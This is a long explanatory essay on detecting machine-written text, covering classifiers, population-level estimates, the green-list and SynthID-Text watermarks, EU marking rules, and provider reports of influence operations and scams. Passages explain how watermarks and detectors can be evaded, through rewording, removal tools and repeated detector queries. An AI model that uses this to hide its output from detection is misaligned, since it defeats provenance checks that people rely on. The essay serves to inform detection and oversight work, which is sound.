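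Researchers who have looked for machine-written public comments have so far found few. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, which Claude wrote from the institute's data, covers 144 comments in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings. The detector Pangram classified 131 as fully human-written and only two as fully machine-written. However, most of the comments came from companies and interest groups, so the sample provides little evidence about mass campaigns.

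### How classifiers work

Some classifiers reduce the idea behind GLTR to a single number, perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the text's *n* tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

If the model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the perplexity is about 2.2, roughly what it would be if each word were one of two equally likely options. If the last word is instead "boondoggle", with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 10. The classifier flags a text if its perplexity falls below a chosen threshold.

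Like GLTR, this method misjudges formulaic human prose. It also goes wrong when a model writes about something odd, because the classifier doesn't have the prompt. If a user asks for a poem about a tax inspector on a submarine, the word "submarine" is likely given the prompt but unlikely without it. Binoculars, a method that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, adjusts for this with two similar models. It calculates how unlikely the text is under one model, then divides that by how unlikely the other model's predictions at the same points are under the first. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if a model wrote the text.

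Other classifiers learn the difference from examples. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text* describes some that count features chosen by a researcher, such as word length, vocabulary and parts of speech, so researchers can see which features matter. For others, researchers retrain a whole language model on human and machine text, as OpenAI did with RoBERTa. The retrained models usually perform better, but nobody can easily say why they flagged a particular text.

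If all the human examples in the training set were restaurant reviews and all the machine ones were school essays, a detector would learn to tell reviews from essays. Bradley Emi and Max Spero of Pangram therefore train their detector on pairs of texts, according to their 2024 technical report. For each human text, they ask a language model to write another on the same subject and of about the same length. After a first round of training, they run the detector on a large collection of human writing and pick out the texts it wrongly flags. They generate a machine-written partner for each of these, add the pairs to the training set and train again, so that the second round concentrates on the human writing that most resembles a model's.

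Pangram also divides long documents into overlapping windows and scores each one. The Technology Policy Institute used these scores to examine a filing by the satellite company Embratel. The first seven windows, which included details of the company's circumstances, scored below 4%. Several later windows on more routine matters scored above 50%, and one reached 79%. This pattern is consistent with lawyers writing the core and using a model for the rest, but it isn't proof.

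Detectors need continued retraining because the patterns in models' writing change. A model can become much more capable and still write in recognisable patterns, which may come from the kinds of writing that dominate its training, although *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text* predicted that classifiers would eventually stop working as models improved. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* tracked several of these patterns across the web. Between January 2023 and January 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and words that are common in models' writing, such as "delve" and "testament", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. Those words had been slightly more common in July 2025, at 28.2, so a fixed list of them may already be becoming less useful.

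### Estimating the share in a whole collection

An estimate for a whole collection doesn't require a verdict on any single text. Suppose the word "commendable" appears in 1% of human reviews and 30% of machine-written ones, and in 3.9% of the 10,000 reviews a conference receives. If *a* is the machine-written share, then

1% × (1 − *a*) + 30% × *a* = 3.9%,

and *a* is 10%. The word would be a terrible way to accuse anyone. It appears in 390 reviews, 90 of them by people, and is missing from 700 of the 1,000 machine-written ones. Yet it gives the right total, because the calculation allows for both kinds of error.

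Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford used many words at once in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). They took reviews from before ChatGPT and had a model write reviews of the same papers. From these two sets, they calculated how probable any text *x*ᵢ would be if a person had written it, *P*(human), or if a model had, *P*(machine). They then chose the value of *a* that made the whole collection most likely, by maximising

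Σ log[(1 − *a*) × *P*(human) + *a* × *P*(machine)],

where the sum runs over all the texts. When they tested this on mixtures with a known machine-written share, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the text in reviews for ICLR 2024. The figures for three other conferences ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%, while reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no clear rise. In the ICLR reviews, the word "meticulous" became almost 35 times as common. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to answer authors' replies. This is consistent with some reviewers avoiding work, but a reviewer in a hurry may also ask a chatbot to tidy up notes that contain a real judgement.

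Pangram's 21% for ICLR 2026 is the share of reviews that its classifier judged fully machine-written. Liang and colleagues instead estimated the share of text that was machine-written or heavily machine-edited, so the two numbers don't show that the problem doubled.

The formula depends on human writing staying the same. The estimate will be too high if researchers pick up "meticulous" from reading machine-written reviews, and too low if newer models stop using the words that made older models' text detectable.

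Pew's estimate of machine-written text on the web, the newest available, is simply the share of pages that a classifier flagged. Pew ran Open Pangram, a downloadable version of Pangram's detector released in March 2026, on almost half a million English-language pages. The detector flagged 10% of the pages in a sample from July 2026, and more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The flagged pages include ones that a model had substantially edited.

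Pew's older samples help to show how far to trust that count. In January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, the classifier flagged 1.1% of pages on .com addresses. Hardly anyone was publishing machine-written pages then, so most of those flags were probably wrong. In general, if a classifier flags a share *o* of a collection, the true share is

*a* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*),

where *f* is the false positive rate and *d* the detection rate, as before. With a false positive rate of 1%, Pew's 10% becomes 9.1% if the classifier catches everything and 10.1% if it catches 90%. The headline figure therefore holds up well under these assumptions. But the classifier flagged only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages in January 2026, and errors could account for most of that.

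Jenna Russell and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran Pangram on 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. It classed about 9% as partly or fully machine-written. They read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues studied biomedical abstracts without a classifier. They projected how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if earlier trends had continued, and measured the excess. They concluded that authors had used models for at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because an abstract can contain machine-written sentences and none of the telltale words.

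### Who uses detectors now

Teachers were the first large group to adopt detectors. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added one in April 2023 and ran it on more than 200 million papers in the first year. The detector flagged about 3% of them as at least 80% machine-written. Smaller products have followed, including an add-on from Pangram Labs that gives teachers a report on each assignment in Google Classroom. Pangram also supplies a tool for screening scientific manuscripts (Pangram, 2026).

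On 21 July 2026, Substack, a platform where writers sell newsletter subscriptions, gave readers a detector. McPhee's *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (2026) reports that anyone reading a new post on the web can select "scan for AI text" to get a percentage from Pangram. According to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026), the scan also covers comments and short notes but needs more than 100 words. This minimum excludes most of the short posts that OpenAI had come to see as a danger by 2022. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* mentions that LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting apparent "AI slop", which relies on readers' own judgement.

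Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, doesn't object to every use of a language model. He told readers that the problem was a mismatch between what they expected and what they got. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes him as saying that doubt about what is real also hurts writers who use AI thoughtfully. Engadget's *Substack is adding an AI detection feature* reports that Substack therefore gave writers a space to explain how they use it. Some writers still dislike the scans. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter quoted by 404 Media, warned that one false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. An editor who suspects a submission can ask the writer privately, but on Substack any reader can run the scan and publish the result.

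### When machine text is not misuse

Even if all these counts are accurate, they may be weak evidence of misuse. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, but it didn't help them understand the policy. Someone who struggles to write may use a model to express a sincere opinion. If an agency used a detector to discard that comment, it would exclude the kind of person a consultation is supposed to reach.

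It is also unclear whether worthless comments are overwhelming agencies. *DOCKET (2026)*, a study of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, found that commenters addressed specific provisions and brought specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording in 11–26% of cases. Campaigners could have swamped a few consultations without much changing these averages, but the findings count against screening every comment as a precaution.

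Supporters of detectors can reply that large volumes of machine-written text do damage even if the people submitting it are sincere. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then sends a comment on every project under review. The objector may be sincere, but planners still have to read comments from someone who may never have looked at the plans. Stack Overflow's volunteers had the same problem with users who only wanted to help.

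This reply shows that readers need a way to sort what they receive, but they don't have to sort it by who wrote it. ICLR could reject a paper for invented references whether a person or a model had made them up. An agency can ignore a comment that doesn't address the proposal. Officials should want to read a machine-written comment that points out a real error in a rule.

The case for detectors is stronger where people have promised to do the writing themselves, or where the writing is supposed to show what they can do. ICML's strict reviewers had agreed not to use a model, so even an excellent machine-written review broke the agreement. Clarke wanted to buy stories written by people. A teacher sets an essay to find out what a student understands, and a good essay by a model can mislead her more than a bad one, because it hides that the student needs help.

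## The view that model makers should mark their text

ICML's organisers caught reviewers by planting two phrases in each paper before review. A provider could similarly mark everything its model writes. The provider runs the program that draws each word at random, so it can make the draws follow a secret pattern and later test any text for that pattern. Supporters of this kind of watermark think it will have to replace classifiers as models improve.

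Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that a classifier's accuracy depends on how much machine writing differs from human writing in general. Developers train models on human writing, so text from better models could be harder to classify. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023, citing low accuracy. A watermark avoids this problem because the provider adds the difference and can keep adding it however well the model writes. So far, though, even very capable models still produce recognisable patterns.

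In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a watermark he was developing at OpenAI. He hoped the watermark would make it harder for students to plagiarise, for propagandists to mass-produce comments, and for anyone to imitate a person's writing style to incriminate them. His example of propaganda was flooding blogs with on-topic comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a task that would no longer require a building full of trolls in Moscow.

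Aaronson also argued more generally that a watermark would work against most harmful uses of GPT at once, because most of the ones he could think of required hiding GPT's involvement. This fits many of the documented cases. The people who sent machine-written stories to Clarkesworld, for example, needed Neil Clarke to believe that a person had written them. But a watermark only hinders a deceiver if the text carries one and someone who receives the text tests for it. Weiss and Kilcher ran their models themselves, so no provider could have marked their text.

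Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published the first widely discussed watermark design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The misuses they name are election manipulation and social engineering (tricking people into giving something away) by social media bots, fake news, and cheating on essays and coding assignments. Apart from misuse, they note that developers want to keep machine-written text out of the data they use to train later models.

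In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) propose a law that would bar organisations from releasing a model to the public until they had demonstrated a reliable detector for its output. They argue that the rule is technically feasible, and they want the detector to be a public tool that anyone can use to check any text. The twelve authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The abstract justifies the rule by citing "a range of new risks" but does not list them.

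The proposal leaves the choice of method open, so a provider could search its stored records instead of using a watermark. Aaronson saw two difficulties with this. Answering questions about one text might reveal how other people had used the model. A search would also match text that the model had produced only because it was the obvious thing to write, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. He thought a database might still be necessary in high-stakes cases such as police investigations.

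### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark works by making some words slightly more likely than others, and changing which words those are at every step:

1. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, as it would anyway.
2. The program puts the previous token through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number. It uses that number to start a random number generator.
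3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a set share *c* of the tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
4. The program adds a constant to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

In one of their examples, the green list is a quarter of the vocabulary and the constant is 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. In the sentence that begins "The council should reject the", the model gave 40% to "proposal" and 25% to "plan". If "plan" is green, "proposal" and "application" are red, and a quarter of the remaining probability belongs to green tokens, the chance of "plan" rises to 62% and that of "proposal" falls to 13%. Readers won't notice, because either word makes a reasonable sentence.

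The constant has almost no effect where the model is nearly certain. After "Barack", the model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, and even if "Obama" is red, that probability stays above 99%. In a simpler version of the scheme, the program never picks a red token. That makes the watermark easier to detect, but if "Obama" were on the red list for "Barack", the model could never write "Barack Obama".

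Testing a text doesn't require the language model. Anyone with the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the green list at each position and count how many of the text's tokens are on it. A writer who doesn't know the lists will pick green tokens at about the rate *c*. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

*z* = (*g* − *cT*) / √(*Tc*(1 − *c*)),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *g* the number of green ones found. For a text of 200 tokens with *c* = 0.25, the expected count is 50. If the tester finds 80, the excess is 30. The square root, which is the typical size of chance variation, is about 6.1, so *z* is about 4.9.

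Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when *z* exceeds 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 human texts. At this threshold, the newspaper editor in the earlier example could expect fewer than one false accusation among the 9,500 human letters, instead of 95.

That calculation assumes each token is independent, which isn't quite true. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human-written article that uses the full name thirty times could score suspiciously high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

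### The SynthID-Text tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, influences the draw in a different way. Google has used it in Gemini since that year, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. The program chooses each token by holding a small knockout tournament:

1. It draws several candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, and the same word can come up more than once.
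2. It uses a secret key and the few preceding tokens to calculate a random-looking number for each candidate.
3. It compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher number, choosing at random if they tie.
4. It repeats this with new numbers in each round, until one candidate is left to become the next token.

Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers for every token in a suspect text and average them. Tokens that won tournaments have higher numbers on average than tokens a person chose.

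A tournament with only two candidates shows where the signal comes from. Suppose each word's number is 0 or 1, with equal probability. If the candidates are different words, the winner has a 75% chance of having a 1, because that is the chance that at least one candidate has a 1. A word chosen by a person has a 1 only half the time. If both candidates are the same word, they have the same number, so the winner also has a 1 only half the time.

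After "The council should reject the", two draws produce different words about 77% of the time, which raises the expected number from 0.50 to 0.69. After "Barack", both draws are nearly always "Obama", so the expected number stays at 0.50. Predictable text therefore carries little signal in either scheme. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when their test missed a marked text, the model had typically reproduced human writing from its training data. Computer code and short factual answers are also hard to mark because they are predictable.

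A watermark is harder to detect in a short text because chance has more influence on a small sample. In the green-list example, 80 green tokens out of 200 gave a *z* of 4.9. A 50-token text with the same proportion has 20 green tokens, where 12.5 would be expected by chance, and its *z* is only about 2.4, well below the threshold.

The green list changes the model's probabilities at each step, while SynthID-Text's standard setting leaves them unchanged for any single reply. Likely words fill more of the places in the tournament, and to anyone without the key, every place is equally likely to win. Each word therefore wins as often as the model would have picked it. However, if the key stays fixed, several replies to the same prompt will resemble one another more than usual. Another SynthID-Text setting shifts the probabilities to make the signal stronger.

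### Why OpenAI withheld its watermark in 2024

Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include his watermark in future versions of GPT. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company had a text watermark but had not released it. According to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, staff had debated the project for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about a year. One person told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

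OpenAI gave its reasons the same day, in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermark highly accurate but trivial for bad actors to get round, for instance by having another model reword the text. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in English as a second language. Its third concern was that even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations if people test enough text. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, testing a billion human texts would produce 30,000 false accusations.

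OpenAI was also looking at signed metadata, which records a file's origin and carries a cryptographic signature. The company said that, because of the signature, this method produces no false positives. But metadata is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone pastes a letter into a web form. OpenAI has since acknowledged that people can strip metadata, or lose it by uploading a file or taking a screenshot. The company had given priority to marking images, audio and video, which it said most people considered riskier. The incident counts support that priority, since most of the entries did not involve text.

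The Journal reported a commercial reason against watermarking that OpenAI's update did not mention. In an April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use it less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes this figure and concludes that a watermark is ineffective and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat can switch to a model without one.

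People don't always do what they tell a survey they will, so the loss might have been much smaller. Still, marking does give users a reason to leave. In another survey that month, OpenAI found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But many who would benefit from one, such as teachers and editors, receive text that other people have produced with ChatGPT. The provider earns its money from the account holders, who gain nothing from the mark and may have something to hide. If only one company marks its text, it bears the whole loss, which is the best argument for Knott and colleagues' proposal to bind every provider by law.

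### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The rule covers text, images, audio and video. It exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

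The Act does not prescribe a method, so the European Commission's AI Office issued a voluntary Code of Practice. About 190 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Nemecek and colleagues note that the Code accepts watermarking as one way to mark text and commits its signatories to providing detection systems. For text, it sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that, as were Weiss's Medicaid comments.

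The law's stated aim is transparency. Article 50 is headed "Transparency obligations", and the Code's full title is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. Recital 133 of the Act includes misuse among its reasons, saying that synthetic content is becoming hard to recognise and raises new risks of "misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception". The recital cites no documented case and doesn't estimate how often these harms occur. It also covers every medium, so it doesn't show that machine-written text in particular was causing enough harm to need marking.

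Other parts of Article 50 permit some machine-written text to go undisclosed. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, explains that publishers generally have to disclose AI-generated text only if it informs the public about matters of public interest. Even then, they don't have to disclose it if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it, as when a newspaper prints an article that its editor has checked.

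Whether marking works depends on its aim. A mark in most of what ChatGPT and Claude produce does a good deal to help people learn where ordinary text came from, even if some users remove it. It probably does less against misuse, because Aaronson's propagandists and Clarke's spammers have the strongest reason to remove the mark or choose a model without one.

### How Claude and ChatGPT mark text

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. Its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the AI Act as the reason. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. In October, OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents textGrain as a response to the same law and describes text watermarking as an early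 technology with significant limitations.

OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" before marking text anywhere else by default. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carried its watermark by November.

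| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Start | August 2026 for new models; many older ones by November | Announced on 5 October 2026, for rollout over the following weeks |
| Users whose text carries the mark | All users of supported models, worldwide, with no opt-out | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU |
| Developers who build on the models | Marked by default, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Unmarked unless the developer opts in; available worldwide for some models |
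| Who may run the detector | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, on application; also businesses that must check their own Claude output | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |

OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that the company published no figures for the comparison. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source. Anthropic's mark may not appear reliably in text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words, such as the *k* in top-k sampling.

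Neither company lets the general public check a text. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Its tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without naming the user or showing any conversation. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) does describe a public tool for checking images and audio, though. Restricting access to a text detector also makes it harder to evade, because anyone who could query it freely could keep rewording a passage until the detector no longer flagged it. Still, restricted access falls well short of the public tool that Knott and colleagues wanted.

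A university, or perhaps a magazine like Clarkesworld, could apply for Anthropic's detector, but many other people who receive deceptive text could not. Those with access can check for only one company's mark. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that only the provider holding a watermark's secret key can test for it. Nemecek and colleagues add that the signatories have no shared detection service.

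Clarke would therefore have to check each suspicious story with every provider. If ten providers each ran a detector with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of human-written stories would trigger at least one of them. Researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can detect with a public key but nobody can forge with it, so he would at least not have to apply to each provider for access to its detector.

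Outsiders find it hard even to confirm that a provider marks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do so for Claude without the key. He repeatedly had the model write out a number and then choose one of four words, such as names of fruits. SynthID-Text favors certain tokens based on the ones before them, so a watermark should bias the choice differently depending on the number. He ran an existing test of this kind in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says it marks, and detected no watermark.

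Desyatirikov found one way the test could miss a real watermark. When the same few tokens appear a second time, SynthID-Text leaves the next word unmarked. If a provider's system counts an appearance in the user's prompt as the first, a test that asks the model to copy a number from the prompt will always measure an unmarked word. He demonstrated this on an open-weight model but couldn't tell whether Claude works the same way.

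He then redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble the number itself. This time Fable's choices shifted with the number, while those of two Claude models without a declared watermark did not. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand. After Anthropic announced that it had marked the other two models, one of them began to show a shift of the same size without refusing any requests. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but it isn't proven, because an unmarked open-weight model produced a shift just as large in a similar test.

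### Quality, privacy and proofread text

Claude's users reacted angrily to the announcement. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions involving thousands of people and press reports of cancelled subscriptions. A tool advertised as a watermark remover collected more than 10,000 endorsements within a week on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some critics called the watermark useless because anyone could remove it, and others called it impossible to escape.

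The most common complaint was that a watermark must make the output worse. ArentFox Schiff summarises the objection as a sacrifice of precision, since a model should choose the word that best fits the meaning and tone, without regard to a key. Anthropic replies that the key settles only choices that would otherwise be random. If "overcast" and "grey" would both do, the key decides between them, but it never makes Claude use an ill-fitting word such as "nubilous". The company compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi can later check whether the moves follow it.

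Anthropic also cites a trial of nearly 20 million replies, in which Google served marked replies to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But Google ran the trial itself and published only overall results. It also used the setting that leaves each reply's probabilities unchanged, so it had good reason to expect no difference.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 questions, each model wrote one marked answer and two unmarked ones from different random draws. Comparing the two unmarked answers showed how much answers vary by chance. Perplexity, measured with a third model, was 0.3% lower with the watermark for both models. For Llama, changing only the random draw made a difference of 1.5%. A language model used as a judge rated most pairs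 as ties and chose the marked and unmarked answers about equally often in the rest.

They then repeated the comparison on 364 programming problems. Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, a larger drop than chance would explain. So there is some support for the complaint about code but little for the one about prose. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because the models had so few choices to make. Anthropic says that code carries less of the mark for that reason, and that the mark has a negligible effect on it.

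These experiments test the published method rather than Claude, the model users complained about. Anthropic's description fits the setting that leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the company has not published its settings or released matched outputs with and without the mark. Its own tests, which nobody outside the company can repeat, found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

Other users feared that the mark secretly identified them. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor the key contains any information about a user, an organisation or a conversation. The published SynthID-Text method doesn't embed such information either. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and find the source of a text by checking which key fits. The text would look the same from outside, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove whether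 it does this. Only an auditor with access to the keys could find out. A provider that stores conversations can already search them for a suspect passage, so a watermark would mainly add a risk for its users after those records are deleted.

The objection about proofreading is harder to answer. Axios warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release they had written themselves could put an AI signature on it. Anthropic replies that the mark attaches only to words that Claude chooses. Correcting a few commas will probably leave too little of the mark to detect, but rewriting half the sentences may well leave enough. Anthropic concedes that the mark cannot be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

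A translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude generates every word. Suppose a woman writes a letter in Polish to a planning office about the road outside her house, and has Claude translate it. A detector would correctly flag the translation as machine-written, but an official who took that as evidence of a fake campaign would be wrong. OpenAI raised the same concern in 2024 about people who write in English as a second language. Nemecek and colleagues say that nobody knows how often detectors flag human writing that a model has edited, because measuring this would require access to the providers' detectors.

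### Whether providers have reason to mark text well

Article 50 removes part of the problem that Willison described, since a provider in the EU no longer loses customers to rivals that are free to leave their text unmarked. The incentive to leave text unmarked remains outside the EU, where OpenAI marks nothing by default, so a customer in Chicago who dislikes watermarks has a reason to prefer ChatGPT to Claude. Anthropic accepted that disadvantage, although its explanation suggests that it did so partly because it lacked a reliable way to mark only European text. Analysts at Gartner, a research firm, told Information Age that they expect the new rules to push some workers towards AI tools that their employers have not approved.

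The law also gives providers little reason to mark text strongly. Users complain about quality and privacy, while the people who would benefit from a stronger signal can rarely measure it. In code, for example, a watermark may slightly reduce accuracy and detection barely works anyway, so a provider has a strong reason to switch the watermark off where the model has few choices of what to write next. Nemecek and colleagues note that no company discloses whether it does this, or for how much of its output.

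Supporters of marking propose that providers publish matched outputs with and without the watermark, a detector that reports its score, and the settings in use. They also want accredited auditors to inspect the keys, researchers to agree on a common test, and people to be able to dispute a result without going through the company that produced it. The matched outputs would be easy to produce, because a provider can turn the watermark on and off. The audits will take longer, because no organisation yet exists to accredit the auditors.

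## The view that accounts and behaviour should be watched instead of text

Even if every provider marked its text well, the people behind an influence operation could write their posts by hand. They would find it much harder to operate without accounts, websites, a way to pay for them, and a posting schedule that lets a few staff pass for hundreds of strangers. On this view, providers and social media platforms should watch for those things and treat the wording of a post as weak evidence.

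Text is the easiest part of an operation to change. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. One published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that somebody had removed the em dashes. In a more elaborate case, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. A classifier that looks for typical chatbot prose may find little of it in such messages.

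Providers can also see what their users ask for. A Kenyan user had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. A provider that sees this request can recognise the scheme, even though any one of the tweets could pass for a sincere opinion.

Platforms have the advantage of seeing which accounts act together. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, got seven tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, so they looked to readers like the posts of six people with similar opinions.

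### Influence operations from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* announced the first five influence operations the company had found among its users. It named one Bad Grammar, for its poor English. Unidentified operators in Russia used OpenAI's models to debug a program that posted on Telegram and to write short political comments in Russian and English for it to post. They targeted readers in Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. OpenAI saw no sign that the operation had reached a real audience, and did not say how many comments the operators posted or what first exposed them.

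Telegram users could have recognised at least one of the comments as machine-written without any tool, because, according to Quartz, it opened with a chatbot's explanation that it could not play "a 57-year-old Jew named Ethan Goldstein". But only OpenAI could see the same people asking for help with the posting program, which was better evidence of an organised campaign than any single comment. All five operations also posted material that people had written or copied, so even a perfect text detector would have found only part of what they posted. Michigan Public (2024) reports that OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo described the operations as mixing human and AI work, not replacing one with the other.

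A case from the following year included activity with no text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each persona a political leaning, then had Claude decide whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore posts. Claude wrote the comments in the appropriate language, along with prompts for image generators. Candid.Technology adds that the personas had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots.

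The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. Anthropic could not establish whether a government was behind the campaigns. It did not disclose what first alerted it to them, but it credited classifiers that check prompts and replies for harmful requests (rather than for signs of machine writing) and tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so that analysts can spot patterns. Watermarks and text detectors cannot identify fake "likes", which contain no text.

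Anthropic traced a network of fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. In its prompts, it specified the format, the exact length and the number of links to other articles on the site. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 sites, under the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments.

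On 11 September 2025, Anthropic noticed that sites in the network had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The owner had registered the sites' domains within a ten-week period and hosted them together, so investigators could link them to a single Claude account. Anthropic found signs that someone with a stake in the conflict had paid for some of the articles, but could not identify any customer. The network misled its readers and took work from real journalists, but most of its articles attracted little attention.

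The wording of the articles helped expose the network, but only because two articles matched. An investigator can notice a match without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the text. LKM could have avoided this clue by waiting a day between articles, whereas moving 70 websites to separate hosts under separate names would have been much harder.

Anthropic says it stopped the network early. But its report covers accounts banned in December 2025 or later, so the agency kept its access for at least eleven weeks after that first clue.

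### Two romance scams

The scam OpenAI calls Date Bait very likely operated from Cambodia. Its staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements for Klub Romantis, a fake dating and escort service, and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "missions", such as putting down a hotel deposit.

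The scammers then invented a final, larger charge, which they called the "kill", and blocked the victim once he had paid all he could. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or a little over $1,200 (OpenAI's figure of $12,000 seems to have an extra zero). Messages the scammers pasted into ChatGPT suggest they were targeting hundreds of men at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

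OpenAI did not disclose what first alerted it in this case, but the accounts contained plenty of evidence. Managers had ChatGPT compile daily reports listing each victim and the amount the scammers hoped to steal. Some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

A text detector might have helped a victim learn that a model had written the messages, but honest people also use models to translate. A list of victims and kill values is stronger evidence of fraud because a need for translation can't explain it. In a related scam, people posing as lawyers promised to recover money that victims had lost to earlier fraud, and they used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

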